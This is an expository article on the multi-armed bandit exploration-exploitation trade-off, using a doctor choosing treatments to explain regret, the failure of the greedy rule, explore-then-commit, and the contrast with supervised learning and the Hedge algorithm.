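# The exploration-exploitation trade-off under partial feedback, compared with supervised and active learning

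## Why a learner that sees only the results of its own choices must explore

The exploration-exploitation trade-off arises in decision-making under uncertainty when a person or program must choose repeatedly among the same options, does not know how good each one is, and can learn about an option only by choosing it. The option that has done best so far usually looks like the one to choose. Choosing another gives a worse result on average if the evidence so far is right, but it is the only way to discover that the evidence is wrong. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists study the problem mostly through a simple model, the multi-armed bandit, which applies equally to a doctor picking a treatment, a website picking a headline and a shop picking a price.

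### The setting

A doctor treats a series of patients with the same illness. Several treatments exist, and nobody knows which works best. She picks one treatment for each patient and sees how the patient does before treating the next. If a patient recovers on one treatment, she never learns whether that patient would have recovered on another. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses this doctor as a running example and calls the outcomes she does not see counterfactuals.

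In the model, the doctor (or an algorithm in her place) is the learner. The learner has K actions to choose from, which the literature also calls arms, and it chooses once in each of T rounds. T is the horizon, the number of rounds over which results count. Every round runs the same way:

1. The learner chooses one action, using whatever it has seen in earlier rounds.
2. It receives a reward for that action, a number between 0 and 1.
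3. It sees nothing of what the other actions would have earned.

The learner tries to maximize its total reward over the T rounds. For the doctor, the reward might be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of patients who recover. She has no practice period beforehand, so the results of patients who receive a poor treatment count toward the total even when they help her learn that the treatment is poor.

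The basic version also assumes that each action has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards, unknown to the learner, and that each use of the action draws a new reward from it, independently of the past (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). For the doctor, this means that her patients come from one unchanging population. Large parts of the field relax this idealisation, but under it the best action is the one with the highest mean reward. Another action's gap is the best action's mean reward minus its own, which is the expected reward lost by taking that action once instead of the best one.

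Suppose a doctor has 10,000 patients and two treatments, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. A doctor who knew these probabilities would give everyone the second treatment and expect 6,000 recoveries, while one who always gave the first would expect 5,000. How well the doctor learns which treatment is better can therefore change the expected number of recoveries by at most 1,000.

What makes this hard is step 3, and it need not hold everywhere. Slivkins compares three cases. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did. This is full feedback: after each round the learner sees what every action would have earned. A news site that shows a visitor one headline finds out whether the visitor clicked on it, and nothing about the headlines it left out. That is bandit feedback, where the learner sees only what its chosen action earned.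 A shop setting a price falls somewhere in the middle, since a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one, and a customer who walks away would have walked away from any higher one. Partial feedback is the general name for anything less than full feedback, with bandit feedback as the standard case. (Usage varies a little. Slivkins keeps "partial" for the cases in the middle, and Foster and Rakhlin use the two terms as synonyms.)

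Under bandit feedback, each choice both earns a reward and determines which data the learner gets. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current evidence. Exploration means taking an action for the information it gives, accepting a lower expected reward now. A learner that only exploits collects data in every round, but only about the action it already favours.

### How the greedy rule fails

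The greedy rule is the obvious one for the doctor, but Foster and Rakhlin show with a very small example that it can fail badly. Under this rule, the doctor tries each treatment once and from then on gives whichever has the best average so far. The rule uses all the data and switches treatments whenever another one has the best average, but it exploits in every round and never explores on purpose.

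Suppose a learner has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 3/4, which is 1/4 higher than action 1's. The learner tries each action once, then follows the greedy rule of choosing the action with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, action 2 gives 0 on its single trial, so its average is 0 and action 1's is 1/2. The learner then chooses action 1, the worse action, in every remaining round, because action 1's average stays at 1/2 and action 2's can't change unless the learner tries it again.

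The expected loss is easy to bound. In the unlucky quarter of cases the learner takes action 1 in all but one of the T rounds and loses 1/4 each time. In the other three quarters it loses at least the 1/4 that its one opening trial of action 1 cost. Together:

expected loss ≥ 1/4 × (T − 1) × 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = (T + 2)/16 > T/16

Over 10,000 rounds, the expected shortfall is more than 625, out of the 7,500 that action 2 alone would have earned on average. This accumulated shortfall is called regret. The bound is proportional to T, so the learner loses at the same average rate in the ten-thousandth round as in the hundredth.

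T/16 understates the expected loss, because the rule can still drop action 2 after a good first trial. If action 2 pays once and then fails twice, its average is 1/3, and the rule drops it for good. Each trial of action 2 raises its count of successes minus failures by one with probability 3/4 and lowers it by one with probability 1/4. The rule abandons action 2 when this count falls below zero, and the chance that this ever happens is 1/3 by the classical gambler's ruin formula. The expected loss is then about T/12, or 833 over 10,000 rounds. This assumes that the learner settles ties in favour of action 2. If ties go to action 1, the rule abandons action 2 in half of all runs and the loss is about 1,250.

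The same problem can arise when neither action has a constant reward, as with the two treatments whose success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first patient recovers on the worse treatment and the second fails to recover on the better one, so the averages are 1 and 0. As the doctor continues with the worse treatment, its average falls towards 0.5 but cannot reach 0, because it includes one success. She therefore never returns to the better treatment, which she has tried only once, even as her estimate of the worse one becomes very precise. The expected loss is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 recoveries per patient, or about 200 over 10,000 patients.

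If a learner following the greedy rule overrates an action, it takes that action, sees poorer results than it expected, and corrects the estimate. But if it underrates an action badly enough to stop taking it, it gets no more results from that action, and the error is permanent.

Trying each action more than once at the start reduces the expected loss. In the example with the constant reward, ten opening trials of each action cut the chance that action 2 starts out with the lower average from 25 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the expected loss from an early misjudgement falls to roughly 50 over 10,000 rounds. But the chance is still above zero, and a learner that misjudges the actions at that point cannot correct the mistake. With any fixed number of opening trials, the expected loss therefore still grows in proportion to T, though with a smaller constant.

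The example shows that a learner cannot count on exploitation alone to uncover its own errors. The greedy rule can still do well under some conditions, for instance when something outside the learner supplies enough variety in the data.

### The same rule with every outcome visible

Two features of the problem could explain why the learner must explore. The data arrive one round at a time, so the learner must act before it has enough of them. The learner also does not see the outcomes of the actions it passes over. Showing it the outcome of every action, while the data still arrive one round at a time, separates the effects of these two features.

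Suppose the learner sees both rewards after every round, whichever action it took. As before, action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, action 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the learner takes the action with the higher average. If action 2 gives 0 in the first round, the learner still switches to action 1. But it continues to see what action 2 would have given, so action 2's average approaches 3/4 and the learner switches back.

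The expected loss from these early mistakes is at most 3/4 of a single reward, however long the horizon. Action 2's average is below 1/2 whenever its count of successes minus failures is negative. Over an unlimited horizon, the count reaches −k with probability (1/3)^k, and if it does, it spends an average of two rounds in total at that level. Summing 2 × (1/3)^k over all k ≥ 1 gives 1, so action 2 trails in one round on average. Ties add at most two more rounds on average, including the first choice, which the learner makes without data. Each mistaken round loses 1/4, so the three rounds together lose at most 3/4. If the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose, the same rule on the same two actions has an expected loss of more than 625 over 10,000 rounds.

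Foster and Rakhlin draw the same lesson from their example, that the failure comes from partial feedback rather than from the data arriving sequentially. When the learner sees every reward, they note, the greedy rule amounts to fitting the data as well as possible, which is the standard method of supervised learning and comes with guarantees. In both versions the learner starts out knowing nothing about the rewards and acts on little evidence. But under full feedback it gets more evidence about action 2 whichever action it takes, while under bandit feedback it must take action 2 to get that evidence.

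### Where the problem came from

The problem began in medicine. In 1933 William R. Thompson published an article in *Biometrika* on choosing between treatments while the evidence is still coming in. He was troubled that a trial would keep assigning patients to a treatment even as the evidence against it grew. Slivkins lists the design of ethical medical trials as its original application, where the aim is to get useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

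The name came later, from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine with a lever. In the standard picture, as Slivkins describes it, a gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay differently. The picture is based on a real machine from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how animals and people learn. They ran mice through a T-shaped maze with food at one end or the other, and for their human subjects they commissioned a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown pay-off.

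The version of the problem that researchers now analyse goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024) lists sequential experimentation and bandits among the research areas he created between 1951 and 1956. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) starts with the complaint that statistical theory had dealt almost entirely with experiments whose size and make-up the experimenter fixed beforehand. Abraham Wald's wartime work had shown how to use the data to decide when to stop sampling, and Robbins wanted to use the data to decide what to sample as well.

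His example was a player who has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, and wins a dollar for every head. He stressed that only the money won along the way counts, so the player doesn't have to decide at the end which coin is better. He thought the problem represented, in simplified form, "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience".

Robbins then compared some rules. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. A player who stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails does better, losing at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run, but this average loss does not shrink to zero as the tosses continue. With success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, Robbins's formula gives the second player a long-run success rate of 0.556, or about 444 fewer successes in 10,000 tosses than always tossing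 the better coin. Choosing a coin at random and keeping it would give 500 fewer on average.

The rule that solved this difficulty adds forced tosses to the greedy rule. Before starting, the player marks some rounds for coin A and others for coin B. Both lists are infinite, but the marked rounds become so rare that their share of all rounds shrinks to zero. In a marked round the player tosses the assigned coin, whatever the results so far. In every other round the player tosses the coin with the higher average. For example, the player could mark the square numbers (1, 4, 9 and so on) for coin A and the numbers just after them for coin B, which gives 199 forced tosses in the first 10,000 rounds. If A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6, the 100 forced tosses of A yield 10 fewer successes in expectation than 100 tosses of B would.

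The forced tosses never stop, so both averages converge to the true values and an unlucky start cannot permanently rule out a coin. These tosses also become rarer, so the average loss they cause per toss approaches zero. Robbins proved that the average winnings per toss approach those of the better coin, and that the same holds for any two populations with finite means. He did not know how small a rule could keep its worst-case loss over a given number of tosses, and wrote only that it would be interesting to find out.

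## How the cost of exploring enters the objective

Robbins judged his rules by their long-run average winnings per toss, which is a coarse measure. A rule that loses √T successes over T tosses and one that loses ln T both match the better coin's average in the limit, but over 10,000 tosses the first loses 100 successes and the second about 9. To compare rules over a given number of tosses, we need to measure total loss, which should include what the learner gives up by exploring as well as what it loses by mistake.

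### Opportunity cost, gap and regret

The cost of exploring is an opportunity cost, the reward the learner forgoes by not taking the best action. A doctor who gives one patient a treatment with success probability 0.5 instead of the best one, with 0.6, forgoes 0.1 expected recoveries, even if that patient recovers. If the treatment she tries is the best one, she forgoes nothing, whatever she believed when she chose it.

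That 0.1 is the worse treatment's gap. In symbols, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), where μ(a) is the mean reward of action a and μ* is the largest of these means. Regret adds up the loss over all T rounds:

regret = T × μ* − expected total reward of the learner

Slivkins explains that the name refers to how much the learner regrets not knowing the best action. Since T × μ* is fixed, the rule with the lowest regret also has the highest expected reward. The subtraction just makes results comparable across problems. An expected 5,900 recoveries out of 10,000 is very good if the best treatment succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but poor if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

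A second form of the same quantity is more useful. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives it in a few lines. Whenever the learner takes action a, its expected reward is μ(a), so it loses Δ(a) in expectation. Summing over rounds and then collecting the rounds in which it took the same action gives

regret = sum over actions of Δ(a) × E[N(a)]

where N(a) is the number of times the learner takes action a in the T rounds. N(a) is random because the learner's choices depend on the rewards it has seen. If a doctor gives the worse of her two treatments to 1,500 patients on average, her regret is 150. Conversely, Robbins's stay-or-switch rule, with its loss of about 444 successes, must use the worse coin about 4,440 times in 10,000 tosses. With a third treatment that succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, one use of it would cost as much as four uses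 of the 50 per cent treatment.

In this formula it makes no difference why the learner took a bad action. A deliberate experiment and an honest mistake cost the same. The learner also can't compute its own regret, because it doesn't know the means, so regret is a tool for the person who designs or compares rules. Foster and Rakhlin argue that a cumulative measure suits medicine because it reflects the quality of all the treatments given, and not just the last one. (A learner that answers only for its final recommendation should minimise simple regret instead, which is a different problem.)

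### Best on average or best in hindsight

The "best action" in this definition is the one with the highest mean. An alternative is to compare the learner, after the last round, with whichever single action would have earned the most on the rewards that actually came up. Seldin shows with an example why that comparison is harsh when rewards are random. Suppose every action succeeds with probability 1/2. Every learner then earns T/2 on average, no choice is a mistake, and regret as defined above is zero. But some action will usually have a higher total by chance, and the alternative compares the learner with that action. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, each action's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the larger of the two totals averages about 28 above 5,000, so the learner falls about 28 short on average. For large numbers of actions, Seldin gives the shortfall as roughly √(½ T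 ln K).

Foster and Rakhlin note that the two measures differ by at most a term of order √T. They hardly differ for the treatments that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, because the expected totals are 1,000 apart and the better treatment almost always has the higher total in hindsight. The choice of measure matters when the gaps between mean rewards are so small that chance determines which action earns the most. When rewards follow no fixed distribution, as when spammers change their messages to get past a filter, there is no mean to compare with, so the hindsight comparison is the natural one.

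### What a trial is worth

The gap depends on the true means, which the learner doesn't know, so it has to use its own beliefs to weigh the expected loss from exploring against the expected benefit. The smallest example of this has two rounds.

A doctor has two patients left to treat. She knows from long use that the standard treatment succeeds with probability 0.55. Nobody has tried the new treatment, and she regards every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), so her estimate for it is 0.5. By her estimates, giving the first patient the new treatment instead of the standard one lowers that patient's chance of recovery by 0.05.

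The result then changes her estimate. If the patient recovers, high success probabilities become more plausible and the mean of her beliefs rises to 2/3. If not, it falls to 1/3. She expects each result with probability 1/2. After a recovery she gives the second patient the new treatment as well, and after a failure she goes back to the standard one. Compared with using the standard treatment on the second patient regardless, she gains

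½ × (2/3 − 0.55) + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.058

This is slightly more than 0.05, so she should explore. Her expected total is then 1.108 recoveries, against 1.100 if she sticks with the standard treatment. If she had only one patient left, exploring would still reduce expected recoveries by 0.05, and she would have no later round in which to use the result, so she should give the standard treatment.

A bad result adds zero to the calculation because she can go back to the standard treatment and loses nothing beyond the trial itself, while a good result improves every later choice. But information has value only if it can change a choice. If the standard treatment succeeded 70 per cent of the time, a single recovery would raise the new treatment's estimated success rate only to 66.7 per cent. She would give the second patient the standard treatment whatever happened to the first, so the trial would be worth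 nothing.

With more rounds left, exploring pays against stronger competition. Working backwards from the last round gives the highest success rate of the standard treatment at which a trial of the new one still breaks even:

| Rounds left | Break-even success rate of the standard treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.616 |

The break-even rate approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, because with enough rounds, even a small chance that the new treatment is better makes it worth trying. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) surveys the general problem, where both actions may have unknown success rates and the learner updates a Beta distribution (the family that includes the uniform prior) after each success or failure.

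Discounting works like a shorter horizon. If the doctor gives a recovery in the second round a weight γ below 1, the gain from the trial falls to 0.058γ, and the trial is worthwhile only if γ exceeds about 0.857. Over an endless series of rounds, the weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives all the rounds together about as much weight as ten undiscounted rounds. In the endless case, the break-even rate is the new treatment's Gittins index, the basis of an exact Bayesian solution.

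As predicted, people explore more when they have more choices left, but only slightly. In the Horizon Task, described in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, participants choose repeatedly between two options with unknown average pay-offs. The experimenters fix the first four choices to control what each participant knows, then allow either one free choice or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* reports that, on the first free choice, participants picked the option with the lower expected value in 33 per cent of games with one free choice, 39 per cent with six and 38 per cent with eleven. Exploring has no benefit when only one choice is left, so the 33 per cent probably reflects noise or misjudgement. Having more choices left added five or six percentage points, with no further increase from six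 choices to eleven.

Averaging regret over the doctor's prior makes it consistent with her own calculation. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines this average as Bayesian regret. If she knew the new treatment's success rate in advance, she could expect 1.3025 recoveries from her two patients. Sticking with the standard treatment therefore has a Bayesian regret of 0.2025, and exploring lowers it to 0.194.

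### Exploring first, then committing

Working backwards is easy for two patients but laborious for 10,000, and it needs a prior. A much simpler plan is explore-then-commit, which uses each action the same number of times and then takes the one with the higher average in every remaining round. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) starts from the example of a company that shows two versions of a website to equal numbers of visitors and then keeps the one that does better.

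How long should the exploration last? Seldin works this out for two actions when the learner knows the size of the gap, Δ, but not which action is better. Suppose it explores for N rounds, N/2 with each action. Half of these rounds go to the worse action, which costs ΔN/2. If the worse action then has the higher average, the learner commits to it and loses Δ in each of the T − N rounds that remain. Writing δ for the probability of this error,

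regret ≤ ΔN/2 + δ × ΔT

For the worse action to come out ahead, either its average must exceed its true mean by at least Δ/2, or the better action's average must fall short by at least Δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of bounded independent draws can stray from its mean, puts the probability of each event at no more than e^(−NΔ²/4). Hence

regret ≤ ΔN/2 + 2ΔT × e^(−NΔ²/4)

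The first term grows steadily with N and the second shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N for this bound, and the bound that results:

N = 4 ln(TΔ²) / Δ²

regret ≤ (2 ln(TΔ²) + 2) / Δ

With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 patients, TΔ² is 100 and N is about 1,842, or 921 patients on each treatment. Exploring loses about 92 expected recoveries. The chance of committing to the worse treatment is at most 2 per cent, which adds at most 20 to the expected loss. The bound is therefore about 112 lost recoveries, compared with 1,000 if every patient received the worse treatment.

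Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, and here it is very cautious. For treatments that succeed about half the time, a normal approximation to the two averages gives a more realistic picture:

| Exploration rounds | Cost of exploring | Chance of committing to the worse treatment | Expected regret | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 33% | 326 | no use |
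| 200 | 10 | 7.7% | 85 | no use |
| 550 | 27.5 | 0.9% | 36 | 533 |
| 1,842 | 92 | under 0.001% | 92 | 112 |
| 5,000 | 250 | negligible | 250 | 250 |

(Below about 277 rounds the inequality's limit on the chance of error exceeds 1, so it says nothing.)

A doctor who explores for only 20 rounds loses almost nothing during exploration, but loses about 325 recoveries by committing to the wrong treatment too often. Extending exploration from 1,842 rounds to 5,000 loses another 158 recoveries to remove a risk that was already tiny. The best length is about 550 rounds. Garivier and colleagues' formula for normally distributed rewards gives nearly the same answer once we rescale it to the spread of these outcomes. It is safer to err on the long side, because exploring for 350 rounds more than the best length adds about 10 to the expected regret, compared with 49 for exploring 350 rounds less.

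A fixed-length trial also runs to the end whatever the results so far. If one treatment is far ahead after 100 patients, there is little reason to continue. Garivier and colleagues study rules that alternate between the actions and stop when the lead is large enough. For the two treatments, one such rule is to stop as soon as one is 15 recoveries ahead. By the gambler's ruin formula, this rule picks the worse treatment in about 0.23 per cent of runs and takes about 300 patients on average. Its expected regret is about 17, half that of the best fixed length.

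For normally distributed rewards and a known gap, Garivier and colleagues prove that a well-chosen stopping rule for exploration cuts regret to a quarter of the best fixed design's as the horizon grows. A rule that never commits halves regret again, because it can still switch when an action that looked better at first turns out to be worse. When the gap is unknown, the best explore-then-commit rule has twice the regret of the best rule overall. Explore-then-commit therefore illustrates the trade-off well, but it is not the method to use if the learner can switch actions without penalty.

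### Small gaps and unknown gaps

The exploration length has Δ² in the denominator because halving the gap between two averages means it takes about four times as much data to tell them apart. Each exploratory use of the worse action then loses half as much reward, so the regret bound grows roughly as 1/Δ. With 10,000 rounds, halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploration length from 1,842 to about 5,150 rounds and the bound from 112 to 169, while the worst possible loss, from always taking the worse action, falls from 1,000 to 500.

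If the gap is small enough, it isn't worth finding out which action is better. At a gap of 0.01, the formula gives an exploration length of zero. Reliably telling success rates of 0.50 and 0.51 apart takes tens of thousands of trials, while always choosing the worse action loses only 100 successes in 10,000 rounds. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that regret proportional to the horizon may be acceptable in such a case. Intermediate gaps are the most troublesome because they are large enough to matter but too small to detect in a few trials. For 10,000 rounds, the smaller of the formula's bound and the worst possible loss peaks at around 230, at a gap of about 0.023.

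A doctor who doesn't know which treatment is better will rarely know the gap between their success rates either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an exploration length that doesn't depend on the gap. Using each action T^(2/3) times keeps regret to the order of T^(2/3), whatever the gap. For 10,000 patients, this means trying each treatment on 464 of them. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected regret is about 47, not much worse than the 36 of the best fixed length. The book notes that such rules often do well in practice.

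The rule is wasteful when the gap is large. If one treatment were better by 0.5, a few dozen patients would be enough to show it, but the rule would still give the worse treatment to 464 people and lose 232 recoveries. Slivkins calls performance during the exploration phase terrible because the learner keeps using an action however badly it is doing. Seldin adds two practical drawbacks of the version with a known gap. The learner has to know the horizon in advance, and with more than two actions, the smallest gap determines how long all of them are explored, including those that are plainly bad.

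### What expected regret leaves out

Expected regret is an average over runs, so it doesn't show how much the loss varies between them. In the example with 550 exploration rounds, expected regret is 36. About 99 runs in 100 lose 27.5 (counting the gap for each use of the worse treatment), and the rest lose more than 970 because the doctor commits permanently to the worse treatment. With 1,842 exploration rounds, all but about one run in 100,000 lose 92. A hospital that gets only one run might reasonably prefer the longer trial, accepting 56 fewer expected recoveries to be nearly certain of choosing the better treatment, but ranking rules by expected regret doesn't account for that preference.

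Comparing actions by their mean reward is also questionable when the learner will act on its conclusion only once. Yekkehkhany, Arian and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits*, compare an action that gives a reward close to 3 with one that gives about 1 in 60 per cent of cases and about 8 in the rest. The second has the higher mean, 3.8, but in a single use the first gives more with probability 0.6. They propose choosing the action most likely to give the largest reward. However, that criterion ignores how much larger the reward is, and in this example the less frequent outcome has a much larger reward. When outcomes are simply success or failure, the two criteria agree, because the action with the higher mean is also more likely to succeed.

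Irreversible harm is a more serious omission. The model assumes that an action affects only its own round. Seldin gives the example that treating one patient doesn't change the condition of the next, whereas successive treatments of the same patient affect one another. Under this assumption, a bad trial can lose at most one round's reward, which is why a long horizon favours exploration. Suppose each trial of a new procedure had a 1 per cent chance of closing the clinic permanently. With 10,000 patients still to come and a success rate of 0.6, one trial would reduce expected recoveries by about 60, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary trial of the worse treatment. A longer horizon would no longer make the expected loss small relative to the benefit of exploring, because the loss would grow with the horizon as well.

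Finally, regret adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people. In the two-patient example, the first patient's chance of recovery falls by 0.05 and the second's rises by 0.058. The total improves, but the first patient gets none of the benefit. Each patient takes part in only one round, so a patient who chose for herself would take the standard treatment, and if all patients did so, nobody would try the new one. *Exploration and Persuasion* contrasts a social planner, who picks each person's action, with a principal who can only send messages to people who then choose for themselves, and applies the same regret measure to both.

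That measure doesn't depend on who bears the loss. In the trial with 1,842 patients, 921 receive the worse treatment so that the 8,158 patients outside the trial can almost certainly have the better one. The regret is 92 whether those 921 volunteered or didn't know they were in an experiment.

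## How the problem differs from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples with their correct answers, called labels, and produces a rule for predicting the labels of new examples. A bandit learner also estimates unknown quantities from noisy data and can use many of the same statistical tools. The two problems differ in how much a single observation reveals and in where the observations come from.

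### Labels, rewards and the source of the data

Suppose a program is learning to read handwritten digits, and one training image is labeled 7. The program can use that label to score all ten possible answers, since 7 is right and the other nine are wrong. It can also score any prediction rule on that image, including rules devised later. Now suppose the program receives no label, only a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If it answers 3 and receives 0, it can rule out 3, but nine candidates remain.

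Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* calls labels instructive feedback, which identifies the correct action whatever the learner did. It calls rewards evaluative feedback, which measures how good the chosen action was but doesn't show whether another would have been better. The doctor learns even less than the digit reader, because a reward of 1 shows which digit was in the image, while a patient's recovery doesn't show whether the other treatment would have worked too.

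The second difference is that a bandit learner's choices determine what data it collects. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, point out that in the standard supervised model the learner has no control over which examples it receives. A bandit learner sees results only for the actions it chooses, and it chooses them based on earlier results. This can bias even a simple average. Suppose a doctor tries a new treatment that succeeds with probability 0.6. If the first patient doesn't recover, she stops using it. If the first patient recovers, she gives it to one more patient and then stops. The recorded success rate is 0 with probability 0.4, one half with probability 0.24 and 1 with probability 0.36, so on average it is 0.48 rather than 0.6. The average is too low because a first failure ends the data collection early, so no later successes can offset it.

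Seldin notes that Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to an action's running average in proofs about bandit algorithms, because the number of trials in that average depends on their outcomes.

### Why fitting the data works for one and fails for the other

The basic method of supervised learning is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the lowest average loss on the data. Foster and Rakhlin prove a simple guarantee for it. With N candidate rules, T independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

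excess loss of the chosen rule on new cases ≤ √(2 ln(2N/δ) / T)

The excess is relative to the best of the N candidates. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is at most 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and at most 5.9 for a million, so having a thousand times as many candidates raises the bound by only 1.3 points.

The proof splits the excess into three parts:

1. the chosen rule's true loss minus its measured loss;
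2. the chosen rule's measured loss minus the best rule's measured loss;
3. the best rule's measured loss minus its true loss.

The second part is never positive, because the learner chose the rule with the lowest measured loss. The other two parts are measurement errors, and both are small because the learner measures every candidate rule, including those it rejects, on the same 10,000 examples.

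Foster and Rakhlin observe that the same three-way split applies to the greedy rule for bandits. The middle part is still never positive, and the error in the chosen action's average still shrinks as the learner keeps taking that action. But the error in the best action's average shrinks only if the learner takes the best action, and under the greedy rule it may never take that action again.

Supervised learning has something close to a universal method, and most of its theory concerns how well that method performs on different sets of prediction rules. Foster and Rakhlin argue that decision-making has no such method, because the best way to explore depends on the structure of the problem. A bandit learner can still use supervised models, as in contextual bandits, but it also needs a rule for exploring.

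### Learning in rounds, with regret

The digit reader gets its data in one batch and is judged only on its final rule, but online supervised learning proceeds in rounds and uses regret, so neither feature is unique to bandits. For example, a forecaster predicts every morning whether it will rain, sees every evening whether it did, and compares its total loss with that of the best fixed rule. The forecaster sees the weather whatever it predicted, so, as Foster and Rakhlin put it, it never has to choose between predicting well and gathering information.

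The running example shows how much easier this is. Suppose the doctor could see how both treatments would have worked for every patient, with independent outcomes, and always gave the one with more recoveries so far. After each patient, the better treatment's lead rises by one with probability 0.3, falls by one with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays the same. Over an unlimited series of patients, the better treatment is behind for 20 patients on average and tied for another 10. If the doctor breaks ties by tossing a coin, she gives the worse treatment to 25 patients on average and loses 2.5 recoveries. The stopping rule from the previous section, which used only one outcome per patient, lost about 17 recoveries over 10,000 patients.

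Seldin concludes that bandits are harder than full feedback because the observation has to come from the action the learner takes, not because there is only one observation per round. In an exercise that separates the two explanations, the learner still sees one reward per round, but it may look at a different action from the one it takes. Suppose a laboratory can test one treatment on each patient's blood sample and predict the outcome perfectly, while the doctor never hears how the patient actually fared. She can have the laboratory test the two treatments alternately and update her choice after every pair of tests. The evidence takes twice as long to arrive as under full feedback, so she gives the worse treatment to about 50 patients and loses 5 recoveries, but that total still doesn't grow with the horizon.

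### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Online learning usually also drops the assumption that outcomes come from a fixed distribution. A pattern in share prices, for example, disappears once enough investors trade on it. The theory covers such cases by assuming that an adversary picks the outcomes. In the simplest version, the adversary knows the learner's rule and fixes every outcome before the first round. The learner's regret is then its total loss minus that of the single action that did best in hindsight. Papers on this version mostly use losses, where loss = 1 − reward, as does the rest of this section.

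Following the leader, which here means predicting whichever outcome has been more common so far, can fail even when the learner sees every outcome. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a binary sequence that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. The learner settles ties in favour of 0. In odd rounds the counts are level, so it predicts 0 and the outcome is 1. In even rounds there have been more 1s, so it predicts 1 and the outcome is 0. Over 10,000 rounds it is wrong every time, while a learner that always gave the same answer would be wrong 5,000 times.

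If a learner follows a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule can predict the learner's next action, give it a loss of 1 and give every other action a loss of 0. The learner's total loss over T rounds is then T. These losses are divided among K actions, so at least one action has a total loss of T/K or less, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 9,000.

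A learner that picks its actions at random avoids this problem, because the adversary can know the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. If the learner chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin and the adversary penalises one of them, the expected loss is 1/2 whichever one it is. On the alternating sequence, this learner is wrong in 5,000 rounds on average and has no expected regret. But it would lose heavily if one action were always better. The learner therefore has to give higher probabilities to the actions with the lowest losses, and change those probabilities slowly enough that the adversary can gain little in any single round.

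The learner here randomises only so that the adversary can't predict its choices. It sees every outcome, so it has nothing to explore.

### Hedge

The standard algorithm of this kind is Hedge, also known as exponential weights, which grew out of work by Volodya Vovk and by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth around 1990. It keeps a running total L(a) of each action's losses and repeats four steps:

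1. Give each action a probability p(a) proportional to e^(−ηL(a)).
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and take it.
3. Observe the loss ℓ(a) of every action in this round.
4. Add ℓ(a) to L(a), for every action.

The learning rate η sets how strongly past losses affect the probabilities. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, a good value is about 0.043. An action whose total loss is 50 higher than the leader's then has about 12 per cent of the leader's probability. One round can change the ratio between two actions' probabilities by at most 4.4 per cent. On the alternating sequence, with two actions and η tuned to match, Hedge loses about 29 more than the best constant answer, while following the leader loses 5,000 more than that answer.

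The proof that Hedge does well on every sequence follows the total weight W, the sum of e^(−ηL(a)) over all actions. W starts at K. In each round it shrinks by a factor that depends on Hedge's own expected loss:

W after / W before = Σ p(a) e^(−ηℓ(a)) ≤ exp( −η Σ p(a)ℓ(a) + (η²/2) Σ p(a)ℓ(a)² )

So if Hedge has lost a lot, W must have become small. But W can't fall below the weight of the best action alone, which is e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best action's total loss. Multiplying the factors over all rounds, comparing the result with that minimum and taking logarithms gives

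expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum over rounds of Σ p(a)ℓ(a)²)

The first term comes from starting with equal weights on all K actions, and the second comes from reacting to individual rounds. If Hedge adapts faster, the first term falls while the second rises. Losses are at most 1, so each round adds at most 1 to the last sum, and the second term is at most ηT/2. The best choice of η gives a bound of √(2T ln K), or 215 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds. Seldin shows that a sharper inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, halves this to √(½ T ln K), or 107. For large K and T, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller bound in this setting.

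### From Hedge to Exp3

Under bandit feedback, the learner cannot carry out step 4. It sees only the loss of the action it took, so it cannot update the totals for the other actions.

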